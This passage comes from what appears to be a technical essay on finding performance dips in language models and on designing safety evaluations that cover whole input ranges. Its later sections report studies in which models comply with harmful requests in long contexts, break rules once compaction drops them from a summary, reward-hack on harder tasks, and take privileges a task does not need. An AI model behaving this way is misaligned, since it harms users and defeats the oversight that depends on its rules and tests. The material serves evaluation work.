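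Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 23, 14 and 16 tasks. A valley requires both a fall and a recovery. The fall from 23 to 14 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, but a gain of two tasks is very weak evidence of a recovery. A tester would need roughly 150 tasks per harness to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 87.5% to 75%. Repeating the same 24 tasks would average out random variation between runs, but the results would still depend on which tasks Cho chose.

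When the variable is model size, chance differences between training runs can also produce a dip. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to count from one number to another, using 250 random starting points for each size. As the networks got wider, average accuracy on long sequences fell and then rose. Among runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, it only rose, so the dip came from changes in the share of runs that succeeded. Most studies of model size train only one model at each size. If 70% of runs succeed at every size, a study of three sizes will still find a failure between two successes about 15% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7). Testing the same three models on more questions won't reveal that this valley is due to chance.

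### Thin bins and uneven questions

Testers often can't choose a variable's value for each question, so they sort existing questions into bins. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, gave five models 607 new mathematics problems, with five attempts at each. The models failed more often on problems with longer statements (a rank correlation of 0.28) and longer human-written solutions (0.32). In the statistical fit, doubling the statement's word count adds about 8 points to the failure rate. The binned curves also rise and fall locally, especially where a bin holds few problems.

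The size of these fluctuations follows from the fit. After allowing for length and for the model, failure rates on individual problems still vary with a standard deviation of about 0.34. The average over a bin of n problems therefore has a 95% margin of about

±1.96 · 0.34 / √n,

which is 21 points for 10 problems and 7 points for 100. More attempts per problem would help less than more problems, because most of the variation is between problems. Nor does it confirm a dip if all five models show it, since they all received the same few problems in that bin. A tester can shift the edges of the bins, or give every bin the same number of problems, and see whether the dip stays where it was.

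Even when every bin has plenty of questions, a dip can appear because the mix of questions changes between bins. Suppose a model solves 80% of algebra problems and 40% of geometry problems, whatever their length. If geometry makes up 20% of the short problems, 70% of the medium ones and 20% of the long ones, overall accuracy is 72%, 52% and 72%, although neither topic has a valley. Comparing lengths within each topic would show that length isn't causing the dip, and so would padding the same problems to different lengths.

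Selection can also distort the mix of problems. Cabrera and colleagues' problem writers kept only problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2 Thinking failed to solve, and rejected or revised the rest, so the short problems in their set had to be hard for some reason other than length. The mix can also hide a dip, as on MMLU, where opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancelled out.

### What the scoring can do

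Researchers have reported "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones seem to acquire all at once. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about pᴸ. For a five-token answer, raising p steadily from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 raises accuracy from 0.2% to 3%, 17% and 59%, which can look like a sudden jump.

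In arithmetic tests of GPT-3 models, accuracy on longer answers jumped with model size, but rescoring the same answers by how many tokens would need correcting showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

The argument applies only partly to valleys. For answers of a fixed length, pᴸ rises whenever p does, so this kind of scoring can't turn a steady improvement into a dip, though it can make a shallow dip deep. With 20-token answers, accuracy drops from 82% to 36% when p falls from 0.99 to 0.95. A dip can also appear while p stays constant if the questions in the middle of the range need the longest answers.

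Multiple-choice accuracy can dip even while the probability the model gives the right option keeps rising. Suppose that probability rises from 0.35 to 0.40 to 0.55, while the probability of the strongest wrong option goes from 0.30 to 0.45 to 0.25. The model picks the right option, then the wrong one, then the right one again.

Several replies to Schaeffer and colleagues found jumps that remain when the score is changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, followed three models through training. On the MMLU exam and a Chinese counterpart, accuracy stayed at chance until the training loss (the error in predicting the next token) fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The probability of the correct option began to rise sharply at the same point. Wu and Lo's continuous score smoothed out the jump on a set of Persian questions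 but not the jumps on MMLU and arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues retrained parts of a small Qwen model from 80 random starting points, and the results split into clusters even when they measured loss instead of accuracy.

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to the smooth score itself. If a model answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487, when the correct sum is 9724, its answer may need only one token corrected even though it is off by 7,000. They also point out that the plots with more test questions use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks small.

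The scoring explains some jumps but not all of them, and a continuous score isn't always better, because it can create a valley itself. The Brier score that Du and colleagues used adds up the squared errors over all the options, so lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, while one that puts all of it on a random option averages 1.5. Both are right a quarter of the time. If mid-sized models differ from small ones only in guessing more confidently, their Brier score is worse but their accuracy is the same.

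*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, recommends checking a jump in performance with a continuous score, questions grouped by difficulty, and varied prompts. These checks also suit dips. A dip that appears only under exact scoring is weak evidence that the model changed its method, though it can still matter to anyone who needs every digit right.

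### Guessing on the left side

A guess on a question with k options is right with probability 1/k, which can look like modest ability. A simple correction sets guessing to zero and a perfect score to one:

corrected accuracy = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

PaLM's four scores on Hindsight Neglect, a two-option task, become −0.07, −0.60, −0.10 and 0.77. The smallest model had no skill to lose, and the next-smallest scored −0.60 because it systematically preferred wrong answers.

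Asking for a written answer instead of a choice removes most of the benefit of guessing. If accuracy on the left side of the valley then drops to zero, the model never had a working method there. Testers should also shuffle the options and make each answer correct equally often, unlike in the Modus Tollens task, where "Yes" was always right.

### A procedure for testing a dip

1. **Repeat it on fresh inputs.** Fix the suspected band and a range on each side of it before writing the new questions, and use enough of them to test both the fall and the recovery. For model size, this also means training more than one model of each size.

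2. **Hold the content fixed.** Change only the variable, for example by padding the same questions. That isn't possible with the number of digits, but the wording, the format and the way of drawing the numbers can stay the same.

3. **Change the metric.** Rescore the saved answers with exact matching, with partial credit and with the correction for guessing. Then read the wrong answers from the middle band. If they would be right for a different question, the model may be following a wrong method.

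4. **Impose each method in turn.** This is the forced-method test. If every method fails in the middle, a better choice can't help, and the band may be hard in itself or missing from the training data. Extra training examples from the band can separate these two explanations. If one method works there and the freely choosing model still fails, the problem lies in the choice or in the way the methods combine.

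5. **Check whether free choice falls below both methods.** Accuracy between the two imposed scores fits a late handoff. Accuracy below the floor, which is the average of the lower score on each problem, points to interference or a third method. In Wu and colleagues' test with 500 names, none of the seven models scored below both imposed methods when it could choose whether to search the web. That is an average over all the names, however, and a fall below both can be confined to one band, so the comparison has to be made separately at each level.

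Forcing a model to use a method can disturb the model. In one case, a note that reasoning was over made a model reason worse. A tester can check for this effect on inputs where the model already uses the method without being forced. If forcing lowers the score on those inputs, the forced runs underestimate the method, and the true floor is higher than the measured one.

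## How often a sparse grid misses a valley

If a model answers 92% of questions correctly at 4,000 tokens and 88% at 8,000, most testers would assume that it gets about 90% right at 6,000, because they expect accuracy to change smoothly and in one direction. If accuracy only falls between the two lengths, the score at 6,000 must be between 88% and 92%. Smoothness alone allows a much wider range. For example, if accuracy can change by at most 80 points per doubling of length, it could still fall by 40 points and recover between two tests that are one doubling apart and have equal scores.

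### The accuracy law

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, turn the assumption into a formula. They define a question's complexity κ as the smallest number of elementary steps that solves it, and propose that an ideal reasoning model has accuracy

A = exp(−λκ),

where λ is zero or more and reflects how often the model slips. This is the same kind of decay as in the Tower of Hanoi example. With λ = 0.05, accuracy is 61% at 10 steps, 37% at 20 and 22% at 30. A tester who trusted the law could measure accuracy at 10 steps, work out λ and skip the other tests.

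Zhang and colleagues derive the law from two premises. The first, which a valley violates, is that accuracy is never higher on a more complex question. The second is that accuracies multiply when a prompt combines two independent questions, so 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.56.

They tested both premises on ten open models. To test the first, they wrote 40 puzzles that repeat an operation 1 to 30 times. Averaged over the puzzles, the rank correlation between the number of steps and the logarithm of accuracy ranged from −0.87 to −0.98 across models. The correlation was sometimes much weaker within one subject, such as −0.40 for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in mathematics.

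Accuracy can correlate strongly with step count and still have a valley. Suppose accuracy follows the law with λ = 0.05, except at 10, 11 and 12 steps, where it is 36%. Accuracy is 64% at 9 steps and 52% at 13, so this is a clear dip, yet the rank correlation over all 30 step counts is still about −0.94. Averaging over 40 puzzles could also hide dips that occur at different step counts in different puzzles.

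The second premise clearly failed. On combined questions, the models' log accuracy missed the predicted value by 69% to 237% of that value. In one example, a small DeepSeek model always solved two questions separately but solved them together only 25% of the time. It wrote about 5,700 tokens of reasoning for the separate questions and 732 for the combined one.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known curve of this kind comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. Each model attempted each task about eight times. The team then fitted a logistic curve for each model,

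p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes people, and β sets how steeply success falls. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.86, the model succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour ones. Those two parameters fix the whole curve, which can only fall.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) state in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the horizon is well defined only if success strictly falls as tasks get longer. A model with a valley could have three 50% horizons if, for example, its success rate fell below 50% at 20 minutes, rose above it at 40 minutes and fell below it again at three hours.

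One curve is fitted to all the tasks, so failures on short tasks also change the estimate for long ones. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) notes that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without those failures. A valley among short tasks could therefore make a model look better at long ones.

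### Where tasks depart from METR's curve

METR fits its curve on the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models, letting the rate of increase vary. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures they used.

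Their method would also turn a valley into a flat stretch, because their curve can't rise as tasks get longer. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of short tasks, 50% of medium ones and 70% of long ones, with equally many of each. The closest curve that never rises (by squared error) is 80%, 60%, 60%. So the flat stretch isn't evidence of a valley, but it doesn't rule one out. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the raw success rates, but each bin covers a fourfold range of task lengths, which is wide enough to average out a narrow dip.

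METR tried two methods that allow the curve to rise. One, a local regression, predicted unseen tasks about as well as the usual curve, but it uses half the data to estimate each point. The other averages all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. That window is two doublings wide, so a 40-point dip half a doubling wide would appear as a dip of about 10 points.

One departure from the curve does look like a valley. In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), LessWrong user shash42 points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours and none that take two to four. Kwa and colleagues report that it completed some tasks longer than four hours. But the two-to-four-hour range contained only six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. If Claude had a 30% chance of solving each one, it would still fail all six about 12% of the time. shash42 suspects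 that Anthropic avoided training Claude on cybersecurity because of the risk of misuse. If so, the dip came from the tasks' subject rather than their length.

The task lengths are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of three of the true value, so a 30-minute task could easily appear in the data as a 10-minute or a 90-minute one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty widens the margins around each horizon by 14%, but changes the horizons' doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The overall trend is therefore fairly safe, but errors of this size would blur a narrow valley into the neighbouring task lengths. Tasks of the same length also differ a lot in difficulty, as Moss (2026) stresses in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which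 makes a dip even harder to detect.

### The chance of missing a band

Suppose a tester spaces test points a distance d apart, and the model fails in a band of width w. If the grid's starting point is random, a test point lands in the band for w out of every d possible positions. For w smaller than d,

chance of missing the band = 1 − w/d.

A band at least as wide as the spacing always contains a test point.

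When each test length is double the one before, it makes sense to measure a dip's width in doublings. A dip from 5,000 to 7,000 tokens spans log₂(7,000/5,000) = 0.49 of a doubling, so a randomly placed doubling grid misses it 51% of the time. The table compares this dip with the band where Phi-3 fails with a 500-token reply, which spans only 0.19 of a doubling.

| Lengths tested from 1,000 to 128,000 | Spacing in doublings | Misses the 5,000–7,000 dip | Misses the Phi-3 band |
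|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 51% | 81% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 3% | 62% |
| 29 | 0.25 | 0% | 25% |
| 39 | 0.18 | 0% | 0% |

Real grids rarely start at a random point. Lengths that double from 1,000 to 128,000 include 4,000 and 8,000 but nothing in between, so they miss the 5,000–7,000 dip. RULER's six lengths miss it for the same reason. Ten teams that all use this grid learn no more about the dip than one team. If each team started its doubling grid at its own random point, the chance that all ten would miss the dip would be only about 0.1%.

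### How many tests each point needs

A test point inside the dip helps only if the tester runs enough questions there to tell a real drop from chance. Let p be the accuracy outside the dip and q the accuracy inside it. The number of tests needed in each of the two groups is about

n = 7.85 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If accuracy outside the dip is 90%, the formula gives:

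| Accuracy in the dip | Tests per group |
|---|---|
| 60% | 29 |
| 70% | 59 |
| 80% | 196 |
| 85% | 683 |

With 29 tests in the dip and 29 on each side, the chance of detecting both the fall and the recovery is between 60% and 80%.

### Two ways to spend 1,000 tests

A tester with 1,000 questions could run 125 at each of the eight doubling lengths. That is enough to detect a drop from 90% to about 77% at any of them, but none of those lengths is between 5,000 and 7,000 tokens.

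The tester could instead give every question a different length, with the same number of questions in each of the seven doublings. About 69 questions (1,000 × 0.49/7) would then fall in the dip. If accuracy is 60% there and 90% elsewhere, the model should get about 28 of them wrong, compared with 7 in a neighbouring band of the same width.

The tester doesn't know where the dip is, so they have to search about 14 bands of this width. If each band has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will give a false alarm about half the time even when the model has no valley. The usual correction divides the 5% by the number of bands. This raises the 7.85 in the formula to about 14.1, and the number of questions needed per band from 29 to 52, so the 69 in each band are still enough. Detecting a dip to only 80% would take about 350 questions per band, or nearly 5,000 in all.

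The dip might also straddle the border between two bands. If half of it falls in each, both score about 75%, and the tester would need about 174 questions per band to notice. Overlapping bands solve this problem but add comparisons, which raises the required number of questions somewhat. Once a band looks suspicious, the tester has only that band to check, so no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary, and 29 new questions inside it and 29 outside are enough to detect a drop to 60%.

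### A good average can hide a bad band

Suppose the model passes all 1,000 tests. If its true failure rate were u, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests would be (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n when n is large. For 1,000 tests, that is 0.3%. But this limits only the average over all inputs like those in the test. For any particular band, n is the number of tests that fell inside it.

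| Share of tests in the band | Tests in the band | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10% | 100 | 3% |
| 1% | 10 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 95% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

The 0.3% and the 26% are consistent, because if a band holds 1% of inputs and the model fails on 26% of those, the band adds only 0.26 percentage points to the overall failure rate. But someone whose documents are all that long would see the model fail about one time in four.

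The 26% limit applies to a single band chosen before the test. To cover a hundred such bands at once, the tester has to divide the 5% by 100, which raises the limit for each band to 53%.

*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) estimates that finding the task length up to which a model is 99% reliable would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. That fits the rule above, since 3/300 is 1%. METR's whole suite has only 228 tasks. METR adds that the share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%, because otherwise a model that fails only on those tasks would never reach 99%.

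### Patterns that line up with the grid

The formula 1 − w/d assumes that the band's position is independent of the grid's. This doesn't hold when failures and test points both repeat at regular intervals. For example, a model that fails only on odd lengths will pass every test at a multiple of ten digits.

Suppose a program processes text in blocks of 64 tokens and mishandles the last block when it isn't full. This bug affects 63 of every 64 lengths, or 98%. A grid of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and larger powers of two finds no failures, because these lengths are all multiples of 64. Testing every 128 tokens from 1,024 to 128,000 also finds none, even with about a thousand tests. A few randomly chosen lengths would almost certainly reveal the problem.

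Regularly spaced tests can also show a false pattern, an effect engineers call aliasing. In the invented example of rotary encoding, a comparison between two tokens fails when they are 9 to 15 tokens apart, and again every 24 tokens after that. If a tester tries distances 25 tokens apart, starting at 0, each test falls one token later in the 24-token cycle than the last. The tests then pass up to 200 tokens, fail from 225 to 375, and pass again from 400. The results show one broad valley instead of the narrow ones that recur every 24 tokens.

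Correct answers can also follow a pattern that matches the grid's spacing. Zhang and colleagues excluded puzzles whose answers alternated, for instance 1 for every even number of steps and 0 for every odd number. On such a puzzle, a model that always answers 1 gets every answer right if the tester uses only 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps, but gets half of them wrong if the tester uses every number of steps.

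### Several input variables at once

A valley may depend on more than one property of a prompt, such as its length, the position of the relevant fact and the number of examples. Qwen3-8B's dip at 4,096 tokens, for example, disappeared when the evidence came first. If a tester divides each variable into 14 bands and tests every combination, the number of tests rises steeply with each added variable. The table again assumes a drop from 90% to 60% and corrects for the number of comparisons.

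| Variables | Combinations | Tests per combination | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 52 | 730 |
| 2 | 196 | 74 | 14,500 |
| 3 | 2,744 | 96 | 260,000 |

With three variables, changing one at a time means testing 42 bands instead of 2,744 combinations. But the other two variables stay at their default values, so the tester finds only valleys that occur at those defaults. For example, a tester who always put the evidence first would never have found Qwen3-8B's dip, however many lengths they tried.

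If the valley depends on only one variable, drawing all the variables at random for each test requires no extra tests. Of 1,000 random prompts, about 69 have between 5,000 and 7,000 tokens, whatever else varies. A regular grid with ten values for each of three variables also uses 1,000 prompts, but it tests only ten different lengths and, with a random starting point, would miss the valley 38% of the time.

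Random prompts are much less useful for a valley that appears only when several variables each fall in a narrow range. If each range covers 7% of its variable, about 5 of 1,000 random prompts should fall in a valley that depends on two variables. For three variables, the expected number is about a third of one prompt, so the tester would most likely miss the valley.

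## Choosing inputs for safety evaluations

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests when prompts are very short or very long, but often complies at lengths in between. A tester who tries only the two ends will judge it safe. No published study has shown a handoff between methods causing such a valley in safety behaviour. Several studies have measured how safety changes with prompt length, number of turns or task difficulty, and most found a steady trend or a sudden step. A few found dips, but these have other plausible causes.

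### Refusals in long prompts

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of prompt lengths in *When Refusals Fail*. They gave four models simulated tools and 44 harmful tasks, in categories such as fraud and disinformation, and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of other text, or up to 800,000 for one model. They scored harm by how much of each task the model completed.

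Padding affected the models differently. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 random tokens, but the rate fell again at 800,000. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding and fewer as the padding grew. The abstract gives its refusal rate as about 10% with 200,000 tokens, while the results section describes a fall by half. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length.

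DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to showing a valley. Its harm score rose slightly as the context grew to 50,000 tokens, then returned to about its starting level near the model's 128,000-token limit, where refusals jumped. With only 44 tasks, the slight rise could easily be due to chance, and there is no evidence that the model changed methods.

A low harm score can also mean that a model has stopped working. With 200,000 tokens of padding, Grok 4 Fast scored zero on harmless tasks too. This loss of ability could produce a valley without any handoff. Suppose that, as padding grows, a model refuses 80%, 40% and then 10% of harmful tasks, and completes 90%, 70% and then 5% of those it attempts. It completes 18%, 42% and about 5% of all the harmful tasks, so it does the most harm at the middle length. Testing the model on harmless tasks of the same kind would reveal the cause, because it would fail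 those too at the greatest length.

Refusals can also rise for reasons unrelated to safety. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked models harmless questions about an invented world, some of which contained a false statement. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of those when given 2,000 tokens of background text and 79% when given 512,000.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports an apparent dip in safety on ordinary harmful requests. GPT-oss-20b handled 98 of 100 requests safely with no added text, 88 with 16,000 tokens and 92 with 64,000. The recovery is four requests, which is well within chance. The number handled safely by the larger GPT-oss-120b fell at each step, from 97 to 95 to 91.

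### Longer conversations

The largest dip appears over the turns of a conversation. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 three-turn conversations in which someone with a serious illness wants to treat it without a doctor and keeps asking about medicines. The models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second and 53.1% of third. With 4,000 conversations in total, the ten-point improvement from the second reply to the third isn't due to chance.

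But the question changed along with the turn. The second and third messages came from seven types, such as asking about a dose or what other people take, and the types that draw out unsafe answers may have been more common among the second messages. Swapping the second and third messages would show whether the turn or the question causes the dip.

Other studies found that models did worse as conversations went on. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models followed their instructions less and less reliably, even when they had only a single instruction from the first turn. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), the share of safe replies kept falling between turn 11 and turn 101, and fell to 15% for one Gemma model.

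*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) found a step instead. When users pressed Gemini Flash-Lite for more, the share of runs in which it broke its constraints rose from 42% at the first turn to 79% at the second, then only to 87% by the fifth. GPT-5.4 showed no step. A tester who tried only turns 1 and 5 would learn that Flash-Lite gets worse, but not that most of the increase comes at the second turn.

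### Rules that disappear from a summary

A change of method does affect safety when an agent runs out of space in its context window. The software running the agent then replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break it. No model broke the rule while it was still in the conversation, but after compaction the models broke it 30% of the time. They never broke it when the summary included the rule, and broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out.

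*The Missing Boundary* (2026) found that agents always stayed within their limits when the summary kept those limits, but crossed them in 87% of runs when the summary left them out. The pattern was the same in each of five models and four domains.

The losses add up over a long session. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. This stepwise decline would become a valley only if something later restored the rules, such as the user repeating them.

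Some systems instead compress long text into an internal form. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), one such method cut a Mistral model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 63% to 11%. A system that compressed only its longer prompts would become much less safe at the length where compression starts.

### Cheating on harder tasks

Agents sometimes pass a task's checks without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid the solutions to three games where an agent could find them, and made each game harder in five steps. Most models cheated more with each step, though each result comes from only ten runs. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) found the same trend on 89 programming and system tasks, grouped by how long models took.

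A safety evaluation that uses only easy tasks can miss a problem completely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard tasks, but cheated on 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder versions.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested for power-seeking, such as taking privileges that a task doesn't need. It found power-seeking in 1.0% of tasks that a model finished within 5 turns and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. The paper used turns as a measure of difficulty, but taking unneeded privileges also uses turns, so power-seeking could partly explain why those tasks took longer.

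*ImpossibleBench* (2025) found the opposite trend. Its programming tasks have tests that contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. The two findings are compatible because the hidden solution in the games was equally easy to use at every level, so harder levels only increased the temptation to use it. In *ImpossibleBench*, no honest solution existed at any level, but cheating on a complicated task required understanding a lot of code.

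In ordinary work, the temptation to cheat could rise with task difficulty while the ability to cheat falls. Cheating should then peak on tasks of medium difficulty, and a test with only easy and very hard tasks would miss the peak. None of these studies varied both temptation and ability, so this valley remains a guess, but it would be worth looking for.

### Which values the tests cover

Hadeliya and colleagues note that earlier safety tests mostly used short prompts. Newer ones go much further but leave wide gaps:

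| Study | What varies | Values reported |
|---|---|---|
| *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* | Added tokens | 0; 16,000; 64,000 |
| Eliav | Tokens of background text | 2,000; 16,000; 64,000; 128,000; 256,000; 512,000 |
| Jamil and Schmitt | Turns | 1, 2, 3 |
| *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* | Turns | 1, 11, 101 |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Difficulty | Standard, hard |

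These values are also largely unrelated to the points at which systems change their behaviour. According to Salle and colleagues, agent software usually compacts its context when it reaches 90–95% of the context window. For a model with a million-token window, that is at least 900,000 tokens, which is longer than any length in the table.

### Test both sides of each known switch

Software testers have long concentrated on boundaries. If a program accepts up to 4,096 items, they try 4,095, 4,096 and 4,097, because programmers often write "less than" where they mean "at most". This is called boundary-value testing, and it suits AI systems whose switches the tester can list in advance:

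| Switch | What changes | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Position-encoding limit | How the model represents word order | Model configuration and serving software |
| Compaction | A summary replaces earlier text | Settings of the agent software |
| Router | Which model answers | The operator's logs |
| Tool rule | Direct answer or tool | System prompt and transcripts |

One test on each side of the boundary isn't enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Testers should run the same set of requests on both sides. Some failures, like Phi-3's, happen only when a reply crosses the boundary, so a third group of tests should start just below it and end above it.

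If an agent compacts its context at 180,000 tokens, a tester can state a rule early on, then make the forbidden request once at 179,000 tokens and once just after compaction. If the agent follows the rule only the first time, the tester still has to separate the effect of losing the rule from the effect of the summary itself. Chen separated the two effects in GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rule in a long conversation without compaction, broke it 60% of the time with a summary that left the rule out, and never broke it once Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

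### Spread the other tests at random within equal cells

Nobody knows in advance every point where a model switches methods, so some tests have to cover the whole range. A fixed grid leaves the same gaps every time. Choosing lengths purely at random also leaves gaps, because if the range is divided into 28 equal cells, 28 random tests would miss about ten of them.

Stratified sampling avoids both problems. The tester divides the range of input lengths into cells of equal width, again measured in doublings, and draws the same number of random lengths from each cell.

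Each cell should also contain the same requests, because a few hard ones in one cell could create a dip. Eliav gave every model the same 20 "anchor" questions at every length. On the other questions, which differed between lengths, Gemini Flash's recall with one text format seemed to improve from 90% to 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. The anchor questions showed no such improvement.

### Use bisection on the method, not on accuracy

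When a switch exists but its position is unknown, bisection can find it quickly. The tester checks the middle of the range, keeps the half that contains the switch, and repeats. In the multiplication example, the model uses the calculator on 2% of two-digit problems and all ten-digit ones. It uses the calculator on 40% of six-digit problems, so usage reaches 50% somewhere above six digits. At eight digits, usage is 95%, which puts the 50% point at around seven.

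Bisection on accuracy would fail here. Accuracy is 99% at two digits and 97% at ten, so the endpoints don't reveal the drop between them. Bisection works only if the measured quantity crosses the target once, and in a valley accuracy crosses it once as it falls and again as it recovers. The share of problems on which a model uses a tool usually keeps rising as digits are added, even when accuracy doesn't.

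In a safety test, the tester could track which model answered, whether compaction had happened, or whether the model reasoned before replying. Halving a range of 1,000–128,000 tokens ten times leaves a range about 124 tokens wide, which takes 400 runs at 40 runs per step.

The worst results may lie away from the switch between methods, and when the model switches late, they lie mostly on the shortcut side. The tester should therefore test inputs backward from the switch until the shortcut is reliable again. A few widely spaced checks beforehand would show whether the method changes only once. The model primed on even-length numbers, for example, alternated between success and failure with each added digit.

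### Search where failures are likely

Adaptive methods use early results to choose later tests. Suppose a tester wants to find every length at which a model fails more than 10% of the time, a problem statisticians call level-set estimation. After a first round, the estimated failure rates for three ranges of lengths are 2% (give or take 3 points), 9% (give or take 6) and 30% (give or take 10). The first is clearly below the threshold and the third is above it, so the next tests should go to the second. Some work on level-set estimation, such as *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025), also addresses when to stop testing.

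These methods often reduce the number of tests by assuming that neighbouring inputs behave alike. That assumption works when performance dips gradually but can fail when it changes abruptly, as in Phi-3, where a single token separated working prompts from broken ones.

Active testing has a different aim, which is to estimate the overall failure rate with fewer tests. The tester deliberately samples more from inputs that are likely to fail, then corrects for it. Suppose a band contains 5% of real inputs but gets 500 of 1,000 tests. The model fails 100 tests inside the band and 5 outside it. The raw failure rate is 10.5%, but the corrected rate is

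0.05 · 20% + 0.95 · 1% = 1.95%.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this approach for models that fail between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 times. It repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the inputs where failures occur, and estimates the failure rates to within about 1% of their value.

Both approaches depend on which inputs the first round tests. If none of them falls in a narrow band, later rounds will concentrate on failures elsewhere and can miss that band. Some tests should always be spread across the whole input range.

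### A plan with 2,000 tests

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent obeys a safety rule across prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. This range spans seven doublings, and the tester divides it into 28 cells, each a quarter of a doubling wide.

| Stage | Tests | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Broad pass | 1,120 | 40 at random lengths in each cell |
| Closer look | 320 | 80 new ones in each of the four worst cells |
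| Known switch | 80 | 40 on each side |
| Retest | 480 | 160 in the suspected band, 160 below it, 160 above it |

The retest is necessary because the worst of many cells looks worse than it is. The table compares two hypothetical agents, showing the average result for the worst cell or band at each stage. One agent breaks the rule 5% of the time at every length. The other breaks it 25% of the time between 5,000 and 7,000 tokens and 5% of the time elsewhere.

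| Stage | Agent without a valley | Agent with a valley |
|---|---|---|
| Broad pass | 13% | 26% |
| Closer look | 8% | 26% |
| Retest | 5% | 25% |

The first agent's worst cell seems to fail at more than twice the true rate because the tester picked the unluckiest of 28 cells. The closer look also overstates the failure rate a little, because the tester again picks the worst of four. Only the retest, on a band fixed in advance, gives an unbiased figure. It should use new requests as well as new lengths, because reusing the old requests would repeat any bad luck in choosing them.

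For the second agent, the cell wholly inside the valley has at least five failures in the broad pass 98% of the time, which is nearly always enough to put it among the worst four. The closer look then helps the tester find the valley's edges. In the cell from about 4,760 to 5,660 tokens, for example, most failures would come from prompts longer than 5,000 tokens. If the tester gets the edges right, the retest measures the failure rate to within about 7 percentage points, and the groups above and below the valley show whether performance recovers.

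The broad pass could miss a shallower valley. A cell where the agent failed 15% of the time would have only a 74% chance of reaching five failures in that pass.

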